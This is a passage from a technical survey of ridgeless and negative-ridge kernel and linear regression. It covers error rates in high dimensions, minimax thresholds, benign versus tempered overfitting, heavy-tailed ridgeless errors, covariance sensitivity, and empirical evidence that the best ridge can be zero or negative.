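With high probability, the excess risk of kernel ridge regression equals this error up to constant factors, including at λ = 0. The 1/n is the self-induced ridge, because the eigenvalues of the unlearned blocks sum to a constant, so reducing λ below 1/n cannot change the order of the error.

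The constant factors can still matter. For the Gaussian kernel with d = 100, n = 1000 and zero ridge, the comparison model has a variance of 0.07σ², while the effective-ridge formula gives 0.19σ².

Let m be the whole-number part of γ or of u, whichever is smaller. This is the highest degree that the fit learns. With σ² held constant, the excess risk is of the same order as the sum of four terms:

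- d^m/n, from noise in the learned coefficients;
- 1/(n d^(m+1) ρ²), from noise stored in the next block;
- d^(−(m+1)s), from the part of the target above degree m;
- ρ² max{1, d^((2−s)m)}, from shrinkage of the learned coefficients.

At zero ridge, ρ = 1/n and the last term is negligible. This leaves d^m/n + n/d^(m+1) + d^(−(m+1)s), the order that Zhang, Lu and Lin found. The error goes to zero if s is positive and γ is not a whole number, and otherwise stays constant.

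### Which targets keep the optimal order?

The natural benchmark is the minimax order, the lowest order of error that any method can guarantee for all targets of smoothness s. Ridgeless regression achieves it when 0 < s ≤ Γ(γ), where m is now the whole-number part of γ and the threshold is:

| Exponent γ | Threshold Γ(γ) |
|---|---|
| at most 0.5 | infinite |
| above m and at most m + 0.5, with m ≥ 1 | (γ − m)/m |
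| above m + 0.5 and below m + 1 | (m + 1 − γ)/(m + 1) |
| a whole number | 0 |

The formulas follow from comparing variance with bias. In the second row, most of the variance comes from estimating the coefficients of degree m, which adds variance of order d^(m−γ). Learning them removes a bias of d^(−ms), so it is worthwhile only if ms ≤ γ − m. In the third row, most of the variance is the noise stored in block m + 1. This noise is harmless only if it is no larger than the bias that remains from the same block, which requires (m + 1)s ≤ m + 1 − γ.

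This threshold at zero ridge comes from *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions*. Lu and colleagues add results for ridges between the best value and zero. When 0 < s ≤ Γ(γ), the error keeps its optimal order at every ridge below the best value, including zero. When s > Γ(γ), the error exceeds the optimal order by a positive power of d in a range of ridges just above 1/n.

Once n grows faster than √d, Γ(γ) is at most one half. Targets whose RKHS norm stays bounded have s of at least 1, which exceeds Γ(γ), so interpolation never has the optimal order for them. With fewer than √d samples, interpolation always has the optimal order, but only because no method can usefully learn more than the target's average value.

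### Two targets at the same sample size

When γ = 1.5, the threshold is 0.5, and n is about 31,600 for d = 1000. The table compares a rough target (s = 0.2) with a smooth one (s = 1). It shows the largest of the four terms for each value of the ridge parameter, with every constant set to one.

| Ridge λ | Error for s = 0.2 | Error for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| d^(−0.5) = 0.032 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| d^(−0.75) = 0.0056 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
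| d^(−1) = 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| d^(−1.25) = 0.00018 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.032 |

The linear part of the rough target has a mean square of about 0.25, and learning it adds d/n = 0.032 to the error. The ridge parameter therefore has to be small, and reducing it to zero does no harm. The remaining error, 0.063, comes from the quadratic part.

The linear part of the smooth target has a mean square of 0.001, much less than the error that fitting it would add. Ridge regression with the best ridge parameter does not learn this part, so it predicts little more than the average label. The ridgeless fit does learn it, and its error is about 32 times that of the best ridge fit. At this sample size and smoothness, interpolation is worse than predicting the average label for every input.

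Even so, the ridgeless error is lower for the smooth target than for the rough one. Interpolation loses its optimal order because other methods improve faster when the target is smoother.

Lu and colleagues ran their experiments with the same Gaussian kernel and 50 repetitions per setting. At γ = 1.5, their estimated rates of convergence for u between 0.1 and 2.5 agreed well with the theory. The evidence is limited because d ranged only from 208 to 292. Every setting also had s of at least 1, above the threshold, so the experiments do not test whether the optimal order holds down to zero ridge for rough targets.

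### Inputs with unequal variances

The block structure also appears on domains other than the sphere. Lu and colleagues extend their ridge regression results to other domains, such as strings of random signs, for non-integer γ. With a positive ridge, Zhou and colleagues find similar blocks and repeated peaks for product kernels, including the Gaussian kernel with normally distributed inputs.

Unequal variances change the results more. Liang and Rakhlin found that the covariance eigenvalues of the digit images decay quickly, so some of the 784 dimensions matter much more than others. Rizzi and colleagues also study power-law inputs, whose j-th coordinate has variance proportional to j^(−a), for a below 1. The effective number of dimensions still grows, as d^(1−a), and the ridgeless variance still peaks at whole-number values of γ. As a approaches 1, the peaks shrink towards zero, but the valleys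 between them also become shallower. At γ = 1.5, the variance falls as d^(−0.5) when a is at most 0.5, but only as d^(−0.056) when a = 0.9.

Unequal variances can also reduce the number of samples needed. Rizzi and colleagues show that if the target depends mainly on the high-variance coordinates, its degree-k part becomes learnable with about d^(k(1−a)) samples instead of d^k. At a = 0.5, such a quadratic target needs about d samples instead of d².

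## What is given up by removing the ridge, and when is zero the best choice?

For the smooth target in 1,000 dimensions, the ridgeless excess risk was about 32 times that of the best ridge fit. The total error, which also includes the noise in new labels, rose only from 1.001 to 1.032 with σ² = 1. The most general result on how much removing the ridge increases error on average concerns the ratio of total errors.

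### The ratio to the best ridge

*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) compares the total error at zero ridge with the lowest total error at any positive ridge. It shows that the first is at most 1/(1 − η) times the second, where η is the quantity from the effective-ridge formulas, evaluated at λ = 0. Because η depends only on n and the kernel eigenvalues, the bound holds for every target, including targets outside the RKHS.

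The proof is short. According to the effective-ridge formulas, the total error is

[σ² + κ² Σ_k θ_k²/(μ_k + κ)²] / (1 − η).

Lowering λ lowers κ, which lowers the numerator, so among all ridges λ ≥ 0 the numerator is smallest at zero. A positive ridge can therefore reduce the error only by raising the denominator, which never exceeds one. It follows that the ridgeless total error is at most 1/(1 − η) times the total error at any other ridge, with η evaluated at λ = 0. No smaller factor works for all targets, because when the target is zero, an infinite ridge gives a total error of σ², while the ridgeless fit gives σ²/(1 − η).

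Zhou and colleagues also bound this quantity by effective ranks. For any k below n with R_k above n,

1/(1 − η) ≤ 1/[(1 − k/n)² (1 − n/R_k)].

In the benign example with 100 samples, one large eigenvalue and 10,000 small ones, k = 1 gives 1.03, and the exact value of 1/(1 − η) is 1.02. The formulas give a lowest total error of 0.2534, at λ = 0.013, and a ridgeless total error of 0.2551, so the actual ratio is only 1.007. The corresponding excess risks are 0.0034 and 0.0051, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio of total errors is much closer to 1 because label noise makes up 98 per cent of the total error.

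For the tempered spectrum μ_k = 1/k², 1/(1 − η) tends to 2, so removing the ridge at most doubles the total error. The effective-rank bound is much looser. Since R_k is about 3k, its lowest value is 12, at k = n/2. A second bound in the same paper, intended for tempered spectra, is 6.75 at best for large n.

For a fixed kernel with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues μ_k, the limit of k/r_k as k grows determines the type of overfitting. Overfitting is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is positive and finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite and the labels are noisy. For example, if μ_k = e^(−k), then r_k never exceeds e, so the limit is infinite and overfitting is catastrophic when the labels are noisy. This criterion settled a question that Mallinar and colleagues had left open.

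These results all treat the effective-ridge formula as exact, which amounts to assuming that the kernel's components behave like independent Gaussian variables. The bound can fail where the formula does. In the cubic spline example with a thousand samples, 1/(1 − η) is about 4, but one pair of inputs that are close together raises the actual ratio above 100.

### Rare large errors

Two methods with the same average error can differ in how often they fail badly. Zhu and Lu calculate how often ridgeless regression fails badly when the features are independent and have equal variance. They assume that the features have a bounded density that stays positive near zero, which allows normal features but rules out random signs.

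The mechanism is already visible in the exact variance formula, σ² Σ 1/d_j², where d_j is the distance from one column of X to the span of the others (or from one row, if p is above n). The directions orthogonal to that span form a space of |p − n| + 1 dimensions. A random vector therefore lands within a small distance t of the span with probability of order t^(|p−n|+1). An error above x requires some distance of order 1/√x, so for large x

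P(excess risk > bias + x) is of order x^(−(|p−n|+1)/2).

When p and n differ by at most 1, the exponent is at most 1 and the mean error is infinite, which agrees with the earlier formula. At p = n ± 2, the mean error is finite, but the variance of the error across samples is still infinite.

Any valid high-probability bound must therefore grow at least like δ^(−2/(|p−n|+1)) as the failure probability δ goes to zero. The table shows the effect for n = 100, once δ is small enough for the power law to hold.

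| Features, p | Tail exponent | Growth of the necessary bound when δ falls by a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 |
| 98 or 102 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 90 or 110 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 50.5 | 1.15 |

For p = n = 100 and normal features, the variance exceeds about 10,000σ² in one sample out of ten and about 1,000,000σ² in one out of a hundred. These figures follow from the classical distribution of the smallest eigenvalue.

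With such features and a fixed sample size, a bound proportional to log(1/δ) can therefore hold only down to some smallest δ. In the theorems on benign overfitting, this smallest δ is exponentially small in n, so the restriction rarely matters.

A positive ridge λ removes the power law. There are at most n nonzero eigenvalues, and each contributes at most σ²/(4nλ) to the variance, so the variance is at most σ²/(4λ) on every sample. At λ = 0.01 this bound is 25σ².

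Zhu and Lu also let n and p grow with p/n tending to some γ other than 1. The probability that the ridgeless excess risk exceeds its typical value by a fixed amount is then

exp(−(|1 − γ|/2) n log n)

to leading order in the exponent, however large the fixed amount. With a fixed positive ridge, the probability is at most exp(−cn²) for some positive c. The difference comes from single eigenvalues. One eigenvalue s of order 1/n adds σ²/(ns) to the ridgeless variance, which is a constant amount. With a ridge, the most that one eigenvalue can add goes to zero as n grows. A fixed increase then requires a large share of the eigenvalues to shift together, and this is far less likely.

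Both probabilities are usually negligible. For 100 samples and 200 features, the leading term for the ridgeless fit is already about 10^(−100). The heavy tail matters when the number of features is close to the number of samples. Zhu and Lu prove a lower bound of the same order for every linear predictor that fits all the labels exactly, so choosing another interpolating fit would not avoid the heavy tail.

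### Small changes to the covariance

The conditions for benign overfitting depend on the true covariance of the features, which users have to estimate. In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) show that a very small error in the estimate can change the conclusion. They compare two covariances. The first has one eigenvalue of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 1/n², which is the running example when n = 100. The second raises n of the small eigenvalues to 1/n, so each eigenvalue changes by less than 1/n.

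For the first covariance, κ is about 1/n and the variance falls like 2σ²/n. For the second, write κ = c/n. Each of the n raised eigenvalues now contributes 1/(1 + c) to the effective dimension, and the remaining small ones contribute about n/c in total. At zero ridge the effective dimension must equal n, so for large n

1/(1 + c) + 1/c = 1.

The solution is the golden ratio, c = 1.618, which gives η = 1/(1 + c)² = 0.146 and a variance of 0.171σ². This variance does not shrink as n grows, so overfitting has changed from benign to tempered. In a simulation with 240 samples and 57,600 features, without the eigenvalue of 1, the variance was about 0.178σ².

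At n = 100 and σ² = 0.25, changing from the first covariance to the second raises the ridgeless excess risk of the running example from 0.005 to 0.048. With λ = 0.05, the excess risk rises only from 0.0056 to 0.011. Compared with no ridge, λ = 0.05 increases the excess risk by about 10 per cent under the first covariance and reduces it by more than three quarters under the second.

An estimated covariance matrix is not enough to distinguish the two cases if its accuracy is known only in operator norm, meaning the largest error in any direction. In the running example, this error is about 0.1 for the sample covariance, which is ten times 1/n.

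On the other hand, large changes to the covariance can be harmless. Imanov and colleagues prove that adding a rank-k matrix to the covariance, however large its entries, changes η by at most 3k/n. The variance depends mainly on how many eigenvalues lie near κ on a logarithmic scale.

Imanov and colleagues tested how changing the eigenvalues affects the variance, using 3,000 random features of handwritten digits and 300 training images. Multiplying the five largest eigenvalues by 1,000 left the variance at about 1.3σ². Multiplying 300 eigenvalues below κ by 1,000 raised it to 2.7σ², although this changed the operator norm far less. Multiplying the 20 largest eigenvalues by 1,000 raised the simulated variance to 3.4σ², but the formula had predicted no change. They attribute this mismatch to dependence between features with high and low variance, which a theory based on eigenvalues alone does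 not include.

### When the self-induced ridge is too strong

The ridge solution k_xᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y also exists for negative λ, as long as nλ stays above minus the smallest eigenvalue of K. When p exceeds n, the training objective has no minimum for negative λ, but the solution can still predict well. A negative λ cancels part of the self-induced ridge.

The next table applies the effective-ridge formula to the running example. The number of small eigenvalues stays at 10,000 and only their size changes.

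| Size of each small eigenvalue | Self-induced ridge | Excess risk at λ = 0 | Best λ | Excess risk at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.013 | 0.0034 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.013 | −0.024 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.255 | −0.68 | 0.090 |

Most of the error in the last row is bias. The ratio 1/(1 − η) is only 1.013 there, so a positive ridge can lower the total error by at most about 1.3 per cent. The best negative ridge lowers it by a third, from 0.505 to 0.340. A ratio close to one therefore shows that a positive ridge would help little, but the fit may still be poor.

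*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a simple formula for the limit of very many noise features. If p features of equal variance carry the signal and the noise features supply a self-induced ridge w, the best ridge is

λ = σ²p/(n r²) − w.

The first term is the best ridge without the noise features. For the first row of the table, the formula gives 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075, but the best λ is positive. With only 10,000 small eigenvalues, the noise stored in them still adds to the error, and a positive ridge reduces that contribution. The noise variance would have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.01 before the best λ became negative.

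### Evidence from data

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, found the effect in liver measurements from 64 rats. They predicted ten clinical quantities from the activity of 3,116 genes and estimated the errors by cross-validation. For five of the ten, the smallest ridge they tried gave the lowest error, and for four others its error was close to the lowest. With only 50 randomly chosen genes, small ridges led to much larger errors and the best ridge was clearly positive.

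They reproduced this pattern in a simulation with 64 samples and equally correlated features, where the target lay along the direction of largest variance. Above about 600 features, the best ridge was negative. At 1,000 features it was −150 in their notation, or λ = −2.3 here. The effective-ridge formula gives nearly the same value (−2.4), but it predicts an excess risk only about 5 per cent below that of the ridgeless fit.

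### Conditions on the signal and the spectrum

In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu (2020) allow unequal feature variances and a target with a preferred direction, and let n and p grow in proportion. The sign of the best ridge parameter depends on how the squared coefficient θ_k²/μ_k varies with the eigenvalue μ_k.

If θ_k²/μ_k increases with μ_k, a positive ridge increases the bias, and the best λ is negative if the noise is low enough. If the ratio decreases with μ_k, the best λ is positive even without noise. If the ratio is unrelated to μ_k, the best λ is σ²/n divided by the average of θ_k²/μ_k, which is zero only for noise-free labels. A target can have most of its mean square in the leading components and still need a positive ridge. For example, if θ_k² is proportional to μ_k, then θ_k²/μ_k is constant, so the best λ is positive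 when the labels are noisy.

Noise always pushes the best λ up, because the variance falls as λ rises. Wu and Xu find that the best λ can stay negative at higher noise levels as p/n grows. They also prove that the best λ is never negative when p < n, in line with Hoerl and Kennard's theorem.

Tsigler and Bartlett give conditions for finite samples. The conditions are an abrupt rise in r_k/n at some k, which makes the self-induced ridge strong, little noise, and little signal beyond component k. Signal beyond k acts as noise in the estimates of the first k components, and a negative ridge can amplify that noise.

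Under these conditions, a negative ridge can reduce the excess risk by an arbitrarily large factor. However, reducing it by more than a constant factor requires λ to be very close to −T_k/n, where it cancels nearly all of the self-induced ridge. The eigenvalues of K_{>k} must then lie very close to T_k for K_{>k} + nλI to remain positive definite. Tsigler and Bartlett therefore again assume independent components here.

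### The risk of going below zero

A negative ridge increases the variance from small eigenvalues, because the variance factor for an eigenvalue s, s/(s + λ)², goes to infinity as λ approaches −s. The rare samples that cause large errors without a ridge therefore cause even larger errors with a negative ridge.

Kobak and colleagues saw this on handwritten digits, using 64 training images and 2,000 random features. In 80 of their 100 training sets, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K was above 100, and the average error over these sets was lowest at about λ = −1.25. In the other 20, the error diverged at negative values closer to zero. As λ decreased, the average error over all 100 sets fell only until about λ = −0.55. Anyone who uses a negative ridge therefore has to check the smallest eigenvalue of their own kernel matrix.

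For many common kernels in fixed dimension, the ridge λ can hardly go below zero, because the smallest eigenvalue of K/n limits how negative it can be. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/k², that smallest eigenvalue is at most of the order of one millionth at a thousand samples.

More recent work treats negative ridges as a practical option. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) describes high-dimensional problems with moderate signal-to-noise ratios where the best λ is zero or negative, and *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) uses negative regularisation to correct excessive shrinkage. If λ may take either sign, exactly zero is the best value only when the bias and the variance change at equal and opposite rates there. Most software allows only λ ≥ 0, so zero is the best available choice whenever the error is lowest at a negative λ and rises steadily from there, as it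 does in the last two rows of the table for the running example.
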